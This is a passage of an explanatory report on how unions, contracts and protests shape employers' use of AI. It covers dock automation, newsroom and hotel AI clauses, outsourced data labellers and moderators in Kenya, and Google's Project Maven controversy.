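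The veto over monitoring does not cover everything an employer does with AI. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The court found no monitoring for the council to block, because staff used private accounts in a web browser and the employer could not see what they did there. Councils also cannot veto job cuts, though in larger workplaces they can negotiate over them and force the employer to pay compensation. Works councils are not allowed to strike, and most small firms do not have one.

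### Dockworkers and the price of a crane

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. It has great structural power because container ships have few other ways to unload on the east side of the country. In October 2024 it struck for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. President Biden had promised not to use his legal powers to intervene.

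Harold Daggett, the union's president, wanted "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semiautomation", The Spokesman-Review reported. The employers offered to keep the existing contract's rules, which banned fully automated equipment and allowed semi-automated equipment only after both sides agreed on staffing.

The strike settled pay, with a 62 per cent rise over six years, and left automation for further talks with a deadline of 15 January. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union. The two sides reached a deal a week before the deadline. A source told Fortune (2025) that the deal gave ports more leeway to introduce technology in return for hiring workers when they did so. Members approved it by nearly 99 per cent, according to Fortune.

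USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, which runs until September 2030, bans terminals and container-handling equipment that are "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote control of the large cranes that lift containers off ships. The contract allows semi-automated cranes in the stacks where containers wait. New ones may be operated remotely, but there must be at least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving both ships and trucks. Cranes that were already running keep their existing staffing. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* adds that the deal bars AI from clerical functions.

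A port that wants other new technology must notify the union before buying it and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If those talks fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and then an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The process can take seven months or more. If the old wording worked as The Spokesman-Review described it, the union has lost its veto over semi-automation and can now only delay it and argue its case in arbitration.

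The contract also contains unusually strong penalties. The union can demand an independent audit of any new technology, and a terminal that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That would cover the wages of about 34 full-time dockworkers at the current top rate of $54 an hour, before overtime and benefits. A terminal that saved more than this in labour costs could in theory accept the penalty as a business expense. But if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, even though the contract otherwise bans strikes.

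Daggett claimed "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive, which noted that the union had earlier refused even semi-automation. Labor Notes was more cautious, pointing out that one worker per crane is still less labour than a traditional crane needs, and that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116.

On the West Coast, a different union accepted automation long ago. Its contract forbids it to interfere with employers' use of labour-saving devices, a point the employers stress in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025). Some terminals there use fully autonomous cranes. The number of dockworkers at Los Angeles and Long Beach rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022, according to figures cited by the shipping line Maersk and reported by IHS Markit. This is weak evidence that automation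 is harmless, because those years included a boom in container traffic and the figures count anyone paid for at least an hour's work.

### Newsrooms

The Politico case produced a public ruling that an employer broke an AI clause, which Hollywood has not yet had. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

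Politico then launched two AI products without giving notice. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on its home page. The other wrote policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers, citing the journalists' own articles. No editor checked either product's output, and both produced factual errors. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favor in November 2025, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) recounts. The ruling left the remedy to further negotiation. In May 2026, Politico agreed to close the report-writing tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

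Both accounts come from the union, but the outcome is clear enough. A clause that required only notice, bargaining and oversight led a company to withdraw two products, though this took 21 months. The live summaries had covered their intended events long before the arbitrator ruled, so a company that wanted to use AI for one election could have done so and argued afterwards.

The clause was also much more useful to the union against a faulty product than against a good one. Politico lost because it had skipped the notice and nobody had checked the output. If it had given 60 days' notice, bargained honestly and assigned an editor to check the reports, the union would have had a much weaker case, even if the tool went on to reduce the need for reporters.

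Journalists at the Seattle Times picketed the paper on 30 September 2026, during contract talks, to demand a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job. Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*, reported that the company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. The union objected that this left out copy editors, photographers and others. The offer protects the work that readers most associate with a newspaper, but the company could still automate less visible jobs.

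### Hotels and universities

UNITE HERE, which represents about 300,000 hotel, casino, food service and university workers in the United States and Canada, decided it could not write a clause for every new device. In 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were due to expire, it sought a right to negotiate whenever an employer brought in technology, even mid-contract. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) reports that, as a result, hotels must give up to six months' notice, explain what the technology does and bargain before they use it. The rule covers tools that change a job as well as tools that eliminate it. Jobs that the technology creates stay in the union, and displaced workers get severance and a right to be recalled.

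The union's former president recalled that technology was the last issue settled both in Las Vegas, where workers were preparing to strike, and in the Marriott strike. The employers evidently expected the technology clause to burden them.

Housekeepers were among the workers with the most to gain from a say over tools that change their jobs. They used to choose their own order from a paper list of rooms, but some hotels replaced the list with an app that assigned one room at a time and put VIP rooms first, so housekeepers pushed heavy carts back and forth along the same corridors. In Las Vegas, housekeepers collected their own data on the problem and won back the right to plan their rounds. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending they still had to do. The union won its largest arbitration awards ever, and the machines were no longer worth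 the money. These examples come from the union's own report, as covered by a sympathetic newspaper, so they are probably its best results.

Yale has a notice clause too, but its clerical workers say it has not protected them. In late 2024 the university released Clarity, its own platform for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. UNITE HERE Local 34, which represents Yale's clerical and technical staff, has filed a grievance. It says Yale never gave the 90 days' notice that the contract requires before technology substantially changes members' work. Yale replies that using AI is voluntary. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) reports that workers describe pressure from managers, mandatory training and job advertisements in which Yale asks for fluency with AI.

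The union mainly accuses Yale of letting jobs disappear by not filling them when people leave, which the union calls "passive automation". One member told a rally in October 2026 that she now does the work of three people. Local 34's membership fell from 4,112 in April 2025 to just under 4,000. AI may not explain much of that fall. Yale paused hiring for 90 days in the summer of 2025 because it expected a higher federal tax on its endowment, and it would probably have left posts empty even without Clarity.

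Whatever the cause, the contract does little about it. The *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022) between Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35 gives a clerical worker facing layoff 90 days' notice, help finding another post at Yale, and a place in a pool of staff who do temporary assignments while they look for one. It also includes a checklist for each layoff, with a question about whether technology has replaced the need for the worker. None of this applies when Yale leaves a vacant post unfilled, because nobody has been laid off. To stop passive automation, a union would need a rule on the number of posts, like the minimum staffing that Hollywood's writers won or the dockworkers' rule of one operator per crane. The Yale agreement expires in January 2027, and the union was still negotiating its successor in October.

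### How many workers have such clauses

About 10 per cent of American employees, and about 6 per cent of those in the private sector, belong to a union, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Union contracts cover about 11 per cent of employees, because some are covered without joining. *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a paper from the privacy group EPIC, says that unionisation in 2025 was at its highest since 2009, while *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) puts union membership at a historic low. Both can be right if EPIC is counting people, because the workforce has grown and the share of workers in unions has barely recovered.

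Nobody has a complete count of contracts with AI clauses. The best substitute is Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. About 38 per cent said their contract had at least one of six kinds of provision on electronic monitoring and automated tools, such as advance notice or a right to dispute a decision. The true figure may be higher, because more than 40 per cent did not know, but some members may also have reported clauses that their contract lacks. Members reported notice most often and access to the data least often.

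If the 38 per cent holds for everyone with a union contract, about 4 per cent of American workers have such a clause. In a 2024 survey by the same researcher, 69 per cent of workers reported some electronic monitoring. The survey also found that workers did not report the most monitoring in the sectors with the most clauses. Retail was among the sectors with the fewest clauses.

### Do unions change how employers automate?

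Members who reported more of these provisions in their contracts also felt they had more influence. Equitable Growth asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, whether they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. Each additional provision was associated with a rating 0.21 points higher, after adjusting for demographics, sector and union, so a member with three provisions would score about 0.6 points higher than one with none. This correlation doesn't show that the provisions gave members more influence, because members who attend meetings probably know of more provisions and feel more listened to, even if the provisions do nothing.

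Unions do not seem to keep the technology out of workplaces. In the 2024 survey, union members were 33 per cent more likely than other workers to report automated monitoring and 82 per cent more likely to report that software set their schedules or tasks. They may be more aware of it because notice clauses require employers to tell them. But *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2021) also found that, among more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software. The study cannot show that representation caused the difference.

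One reason may be that strong workers give employers a motive to automate. Giorgio Presidente's *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023) compared countries and found more investment in robots where institutions favoured labour. The link was strongest in industries that require large, unrecoverable investments, where owners have the most to lose from a strike. Labor Notes similarly reports that the port employers want automated equipment partly to weaken future strikes. If so, a union that uses its power too often may speed up the automation of its members' jobs.

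*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner, 2021) followed workers and local labour markets from 1994 to 2014 in Germany, where workers have strong representation. Robots did not raise factory workers' risk of losing their jobs, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. But factories created fewer jobs for young people entering the labour market, which accounted for the whole fall in manufacturing employment. An earlier version of the study put that fall at about 275,000 jobs. New service jobs offset it, so total employment did not decline. The study did not isolate the effect of unions or works councils, but the pattern looks much like the Yale union's complaint on a national scale.

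#### The economists' objection

Many economists would see that pattern as the main problem with bargaining over technology. In the 1980s, Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed a theory that divides workers into insiders, who have jobs and bargain for themselves, and outsiders, who have no say in the bargaining. Insiders will protect their own positions even if it means fewer openings for others. The dock contract partly fits this description. A dockworker hired in the contract's first year starts at 60 per cent of the top rate, while one hired in its last year starts at 48 per cent, though anyone who works enough hours reaches the top rate after four years. Customers also lose if ports or hotels delay technology that would lower costs.

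There is evidence that unions can slow innovation. Bradley, Kim and Tian's *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017) compared American companies where a union narrowly won an election with companies where it narrowly lost. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so the comparison is much better evidence of cause than a simple correlation. Three years after the election, the companies where the union had won produced 8.7 per cent fewer patents, and the quality of their patents, measured by citations, was 12.5 per cent lower. But patents measure what a company invents, not the technology it buys, such as a hotel's scheduling app, so the study is weaker evidence about whether unions delay the adoption of other companies' AI.

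Defenders of bargaining reply that employers can gain without productivity rising. The housekeeping app made housekeepers walk further, and Politico's tools published errors under its name. Workers often know about such problems before managers do. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that bargaining rights push employers towards AI that adds to workers' skills, because employers then cannot easily compete by cutting labour. It supports this with a case study of Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company, but this is one firm in a country with strong works councils.

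Unions can also accept a technology and ask for part of the gain. When containers began to replace loose cargo, the International Longshoremen's Association negotiated a payment on each ton of container cargo to make up for the lost work. Shippers have paid it since 1960. This kind of deal answers critics who say unions block productivity. It is a weaker answer to those who say unions protect their members at the expense of outsiders, because the money goes to people who still have jobs on the docks. A ban on automated terminals is harder to defend than a requirement for notice, training or a share of the savings.

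### Proposals to widen bargaining

In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute published *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of America's largest union federation. Because only a small share of workers can bargain at all, the brief recommends that Congress pass bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The act would fine employers that retaliate against organisers and stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. It would also send a first contract to arbitration if the two sides could not agree on one, and protect the intermittent strikes that the labour board refused to protect in the Walmart case. The House of Representatives passed versions of the act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither. The brief also recommends a bill on bargaining rights for public employees.

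The PRO Act would let more workers bargain and give them more leverage. But it would leave the *First National Maintenance* test in place, so replacing a newly unionised call centre's agents with a chatbot could still count as a business decision that the employer need not bargain over. Congress might do more about AI by requiring employers to bargain over automation.

The two institutes also want direct legal protection for workers without a union. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), they and other groups urge Congress to set minimum standards for AI at work while leaving states free to go further. They were responding to President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The signatories include the Writers Guild of America West and the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning about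 the dangers of very powerful AI.

Other proposals would move bargaining beyond the individual workplace. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, from October 2026, argues that a high rate of union membership is sometimes not enough. Under sectoral bargaining, one agreement sets terms for a whole industry, so a hotel that gives six months' notice of new technology does not lose business to one that gives none. Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also proposes industry standard boards, public bodies on which workers and employers help set minimum terms. California created one for fast food in 2023. Neither approach fully removes the worry about insiders, but an industry-wide agreement at least covers many workers who could never have won a contract at their own workplace.

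Hertel-Fernandez proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. This would give people a personal reason to deal with a union, which helps with the free-rider problem. In Denmark and Sweden, where unions have long administered unemployment insurance, most workers belong to a union. Running these programs would also keep unions in touch with workers who had lost their jobs to AI, when contract clauses on notice or staffing could no longer help them.

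## What power do data labellers and content moderators have?

Unlike dockworkers and hotel housekeepers, most people who label data for AI systems or screen posts for online platforms cannot bargain with the company that decides which technology to use. This is because they work for a contractor, and the company that uses their work usually denies being their employer.

### What the workers do

Data labellers describe images, sound or text so that an AI model can learn from them. In Nairobi, staff of Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, labelled video from Meta's smart glasses to teach Meta's AI to interpret what a wearer sees. Fortune (2026) reported that the clips came from users who had opted to share data for AI training, and that workers had seen sensitive financial documents and people undressing. Raters score a chatbot's answers or pick the better of two, and the developer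 trains the model to give more answers like those the raters preferred. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules.

Some jobs combine labelling with moderation. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sama's workers labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to catch them. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover overheads, benefits and supervisors.

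Kenyan court records give the most detailed picture of moderation. One example is Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a ruling in a case that Facebook moderators brought against Meta and its contractors. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, who moved from Ethiopia for the job, told the court that the contractor Sama had advertised for call-centre agents. She learned what the work involved during training in Nairobi. She had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video and decide within a minute whether it broke Meta's rules. She had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day. At 1,000 items, an eight-hour shift allows less than 29 seconds for each, even without breaks.

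Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that, in a related petition, moderators alleged that Kenyans earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. Lower prices in Nairobi would make up for only part of this roughly eightfold difference.

Sama agreed in court that the work is hazardous to mental health, though it said it provided professional counsellors. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist, examined 140 of the former moderators about a year after they had stopped. He reported that many still showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. The moderators he examined were suing over their treatment at work, so the results cannot show how common these conditions are among moderators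 in general. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, a peer-reviewed survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024), does not have this limitation. It found that moderators who were more frequently exposed to distressing material reported more psychological distress, though supportive colleagues reduced the effect.

### Why necessary work gives so little leverage

The moderators argued in court that Sama could not call their jobs redundant, because Facebook depends on people doing them. That dependence did not necessarily give these particular moderators structural power, because if one contractor's staff stopped work, Meta could send the posts to another contractor.

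Outsourcing also makes it unclear whom a union should bargain with. In the 2023 ruling, Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta supplied the software, set the rules, measured each worker's performance and calculated the pay, while Sama recruited and trained the workers, ran the office and handled personnel matters. He observed that the employment terms he examined did not identify the employer, according to the appeal judgment (Kenya Law, 2024). On his account, moderators who asked Sama for lower quotas were asking a company that did not set them. Meta's lawyer told the court that Meta had no contract with the moderators and could not owe them wages.

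Sama's initial contracts ran for one year, and renewal depended on performance and the needs of the business. Workers signed secrecy agreements, which one moderator said stopped her from discussing the job with her family. Such agreements make it risky to compare conditions with other contractors' staff or to give evidence to a journalist. Many of the Nairobi moderators were migrants whose permits depended on their jobs, and some were refugees. If they led a strike, they risked deportation as well as dismissal.

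Meta moved the moderation work from Sama to Majorel, a Luxembourg company. Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa* reported that Sama gave up moderation in 2023 but went on labelling data for Meta. Former Sama staff who applied to Majorel got no interviews, and they allege that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. By 2025 Majorel was moderating for Meta in Accra, Ghana, where the Guardian found workers preparing to sue over similar psychological injuries. Majorel's parent company, Teleperformance, said it looked after its moderators' wellbeing.

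### The Kenyan cases

In 2019 Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise, according to MediaWell. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Mersie (2022) reported that he sought compensation, protection for the right to unionise, an independent human rights audit, and the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees. Equal pay would have been especially costly for Meta because it would have removed the main saving from outsourcing.

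Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating content and cut the moderators' jobs. The moderators said 260 people would lose their jobs. Forty-three of them sued in March, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to about 185. They said the job cuts were retaliation for Motaung's case, while Sama said it wanted to concentrate on labelling images and video.

That June, Ongaya granted the moderators almost all the interim orders they had asked for before the trial. He found that Meta was their principal employer and Sama its agent. He ordered the companies to keep them in work, provide proper psychiatric care and not retaliate. He also barred Meta from giving the region's moderation to anyone else unless the existing moderators kept their jobs.

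These orders achieved much less than they promised. Mediation between the two sides failed. Moderators went unpaid, and in December 2023 another judge, Mathews Nduma Nderi, decided that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken an order to pay them, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). Majorel told the appeal court that the orders had stopped it from moderating and forced it to lay off more than 200 people that month. If so, protecting workers at one contractor led to layoffs at another.

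The Court of Appeal lifted the orders in September 2024, objecting that they had no end date and extended disputed contracts before a trial (Muthoni, 2024, *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*). On the same day, the judges refused to remove Meta from the case. Meta had argued that it was a foreign company with no business in Kenya and had never employed the moderators, but the judges held that these were questions of fact for a trial (Kenya Law, 2024, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*). Ongaya's finding that Meta was the principal employer therefore no longer decides the question, though the moderators can try to prove it again.

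They are still waiting to do so. Rulings due in February 2026 did not arrive, and one petitioner said the long case had made it harder to find work, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that in April the labour court ordered a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses to face cross-examination, but the court had yet to set a hearing date. Four years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether Meta owed the moderators anything. Meta can easily afford the legal fees that come with delay, while the moderators have to find other work and pay for their own treatment.

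#### The smart glasses dispute

In February 2026, Sama's labellers told two Swedish newspapers about the footage from Meta's glasses. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 redundancies on 16 April, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had consistently met Meta's requirements, as NDTV reported. The timing looks like punishment for talking to the press, but Meta might have dropped Sama anyway because its customers' private videos had become a scandal. Either way, labellers have reason to fear losing their jobs if they speak to journalists.

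Thirty former workers sued Meta and Sama over this and other work. They want the court to void their secrecy agreements and award them 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. One said that when he protested about the sexual material on his screen, he received a secrecy agreement to sign. The exit form they filed in court bars departing staff for five years from discussing the company or their work. Meta and Sama deny mistreating workers.

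### Organising across contractors and borders

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT formed a union that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* describes as Africa's first for content moderators. Because the union covered several contractors, members could stay in it when a contract moved from one to another. It has campaigned more than it has negotiated. For example, the union and a Swiss nonprofit mapped how data work passes from 39 African countries through subcontractors to clients such as Meta and OpenAI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The union has not announced a collective agreement with Meta or any of the contractors.

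In June 2026, a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the places where they work, Omelo and Nyarianya reported in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The ruling could immediately help a contract cleaner in a unionised factory, but content moderators would first need a collective agreement where they work.

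Unions from nine countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey and the Philippines, formed the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi in April 2025, with support from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. The alliance wants living wages, realistic quotas, limits on exposure to traumatic material and mental health care that continues after workers leave the job. An alliance across borders makes sense when a company can respond to a union in Nairobi by hiring in Accra. But it would need strong unions in most of the places where contractors can hire, and platforms can still look for workers in countries outside the alliance.

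### Google's raters

American raters have some advantages over the Nairobi moderators, including higher pay and a labour board that takes complaints. GlobalLogic, owned by Hitachi, hired people, many with master's degrees or doctorates, to rate and rewrite answers from Google's AI products. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of them in at least two rounds. GlobalLogic paid the raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid others $18 to $22 for the same work. Some raters had begun organising with the Alphabet Workers Union, and two filed complaints with the labour board alleging that they had lost their jobs for speaking up about pay and conditions.

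Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Wired, though it had told at least one rater that the project was winding down. Retaliation is hard to prove in such cases because a company that is winding down a project may also be using the cuts to get rid of troublesome staff.

An earlier group of Google's raters, who worked for a subsidiary of the Australian data company Appen, did win a rise. After a public campaign, their pay went up from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14 in January 2023. A year later Google ended its contract with Appen, which had brought in about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Google said it was making its suppliers more efficient. Raters who lost their jobs when the contract ended no longer benefited from the rise.

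Winning a union election may not help either. YouTube Music workers in Texas, employed by the contractor Cognizant, voted 41 to 0 for a union in 2023, and the labour board ruled that Google was their joint employer and had to bargain. Google refused and appealed. Google's contract with Cognizant expired during the appeal, so in January 2025 the court threw out the board's order as moot.

### How much rating AI now does

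AI developers have been replacing some human ratings for years. In 2022 Anthropic described a training method in which a model, guided by written principles, judges which of two answers is less harmful. Wired later reported seeing internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic's raters were helping to train a system to do their job. In the month of that report, Elon Musk's xAI cut about 500 generalist annotators and said it would hire many more specialists in fields such as science and medicine.

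No company publishes the share of its ratings that come from AI, so it is hard to know how far AI has replaced human raters. The size of Sama's redundancies shows that contractors still employed many people in 2026. If demand shifts towards doctors and physicists, the remaining raters will be harder to replace and easier to organise, but there will be little work for people like the moderators in Nairobi. Expertise also gives workers only limited power, as GlobalLogic's graduates found.

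### Which routes have worked best

Lawsuits have won these workers the most money, though mainly in the United States. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case covering about 11,250 American moderators, or roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. It also promised better counselling and tools that make disturbing videos easier to review. In the Kenyan moderators' case, an appeal court refused to drop a foreign client simply because a contractor had signed the employment contracts. That precedent may prove more valuable than the American settlement, but it has so far brought the Kenyan moderators no compensation.

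Publicity works faster. It helped the Appen raters win their pay rise, and the glasses story led regulators in Britain and Kenya to investigate. But those investigations may help the people in the videos more than the workers who labelled the footage, and workers who speak out can lose their jobs within weeks. Unions have helped workers find each other and keep campaigning, but none of the disputes described here produced a lasting contract with the company that uses the work.

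Supply-chain rules could make the client responsible whichever contractor it uses, which would address the problem that defeats all of these efforts. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, wants Kenya to regulate outsourcing more tightly and investigate the companies involved. Kenya's government has reasons to hesitate, because outsourcing brings jobs that could go elsewhere. One of Sama's former moderators complained in Tech Policy Press that President William Ruto attended the opening of the company's new headquarters while they were waiting for their wages.

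Clients would find it harder to escape a rule by moving the work to another country if the rule applied where they sell their products. The European Union has passed such a rule, which will require very large companies to look for and address human rights abuses among their suppliers. Lawmakers have since narrowed it, dropped an EU-wide right for victims to sue and postponed it until 2029.

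## When did protests by tech staff change a military contract, from 2018 to 2025?

Engineers at Google and Microsoft have more leverage than content moderators. They work directly for the company that decides what to build, they are well paid, and the best of them are hard to replace. In 2018 Google staff used that leverage to get the company out of a Pentagon contract. Staff at both companies have since tried to do the same, with much less success.

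### What Project Maven did

In 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Allen (2017) described teams who worked around the clock and still got through only a fraction of one drone's footage. Much of their work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven that April to automate this. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he asked for software that could detect and classify objects in drone video, starting with the war against Islamic State. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and developers used them to train neural networks. The software then flagged objects in new footage for an analyst to check. According to the Department of Defense's *Project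 Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted the software to recognise 38 classes of object and hoped each analyst would be able to do two or three times as much work. Cukor also said AI would not be selecting targets any time soon.

Allen called the first deployment, in December 2017, a "frankly incredible success". Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, that special forces in Somalia found the first version so useless that they disconnected it, and that even after improvements more than half of its detections were wrong.

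Better software would not have reassured its critics because, as Allen pointed out, analysts can use the same footage to judge whether someone is taking part in hostilities, and so whether the military may attack them.

### The petition and Google's response

Google won its part of Maven in September 2017 through a contractor called ECS Federal, and journalists revealed Google's role in March 2018. Executives told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

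By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The total later passed 4,000, or about 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The employees also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to the petition text reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. More than 700 academics signed a letter in support.

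About a dozen Google employees resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at the company over a business decision. One of them complained that managers were listening less and less.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, initially offered staff a set of ethical principles, Fortune (2018) reported in April. On 1 June she told them that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later the company published the principles as *AI Principles*, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

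The staff had asked for more on both points. Google kept working on Maven for another nine months, and its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, Kraus writes. The principles also did not ban all warfare technology. Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven, insisted that it was not a weapons project, so Google could have argued that its new rules allowed it. Pichai said the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue, according to SecurityWeek. No outside body could enforce the principles, and Google wrote in the document that the list "may evolve".

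### Why Google gave way

There is good evidence that the protest changed Google's decision. Greene said at the June meeting that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). It also seems unlikely that Google had lost interest in military work for other reasons, because Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

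Google also stood to lose little revenue by giving way. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of $111 billion, while Google's main business depended on the public's trust and on researchers whom rivals were eager to hire. Since the contract was about to expire, Google could concede without breaking it. FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'* reported that Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, later said the decision concerned "a discrete contract".

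In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for the JEDI contract, which was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The protesters may deserve only part of the credit for what looks like a much bigger victory. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so it might well have lost the bid anyway.

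### What happened to the work and to the pledge

Maven continued without Google. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Walker told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. According to Kraus, Maven's team kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by another firm, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

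The Pentagon had no shortage of suppliers for Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, cites public records showing that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for work on Maven, and so doubts the usual account that Palantir simply took over from Google.

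Google also continued to work with the Pentagon. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that by late 2019 Google was working with the Pentagon's new AI centre on cybersecurity, health care and business automation, and on research for DARPA, the military's research agency. In 2023 Poulson found that Google had won a small contract to supply the Pentagon and the Army National Guard with AI for processing aerial imagery. This seems similar to Maven, though it is unclear what the military used the AI for.

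In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles. The announcement, *Responsible AI*, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. The new principles still promise to respect international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks, but they no longer rule out weapons or surveillance. Tiku and De Vynck note in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the old list had made Google an outlier among leading AI developers. OpenAI had recently agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril, and Anthropic with Palantir.

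Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post. He had said in 2015 that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google barred any military or surveillance use of its technology.

The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google had announced it unilaterally, so the company could withdraw it without negotiating.

### Three later campaigns

| Campaign | Demand | Numbers and tactics | Company's response | Lasting effect |
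|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Let the contract expire and published AI Principles | Google left Maven; the weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| Microsoft, US Army headsets, 2019 | Cancel the contract, stop all weapons work, create an outside ethics board | Open letter with more than 50 signatures when it appeared | Refused | None visible |
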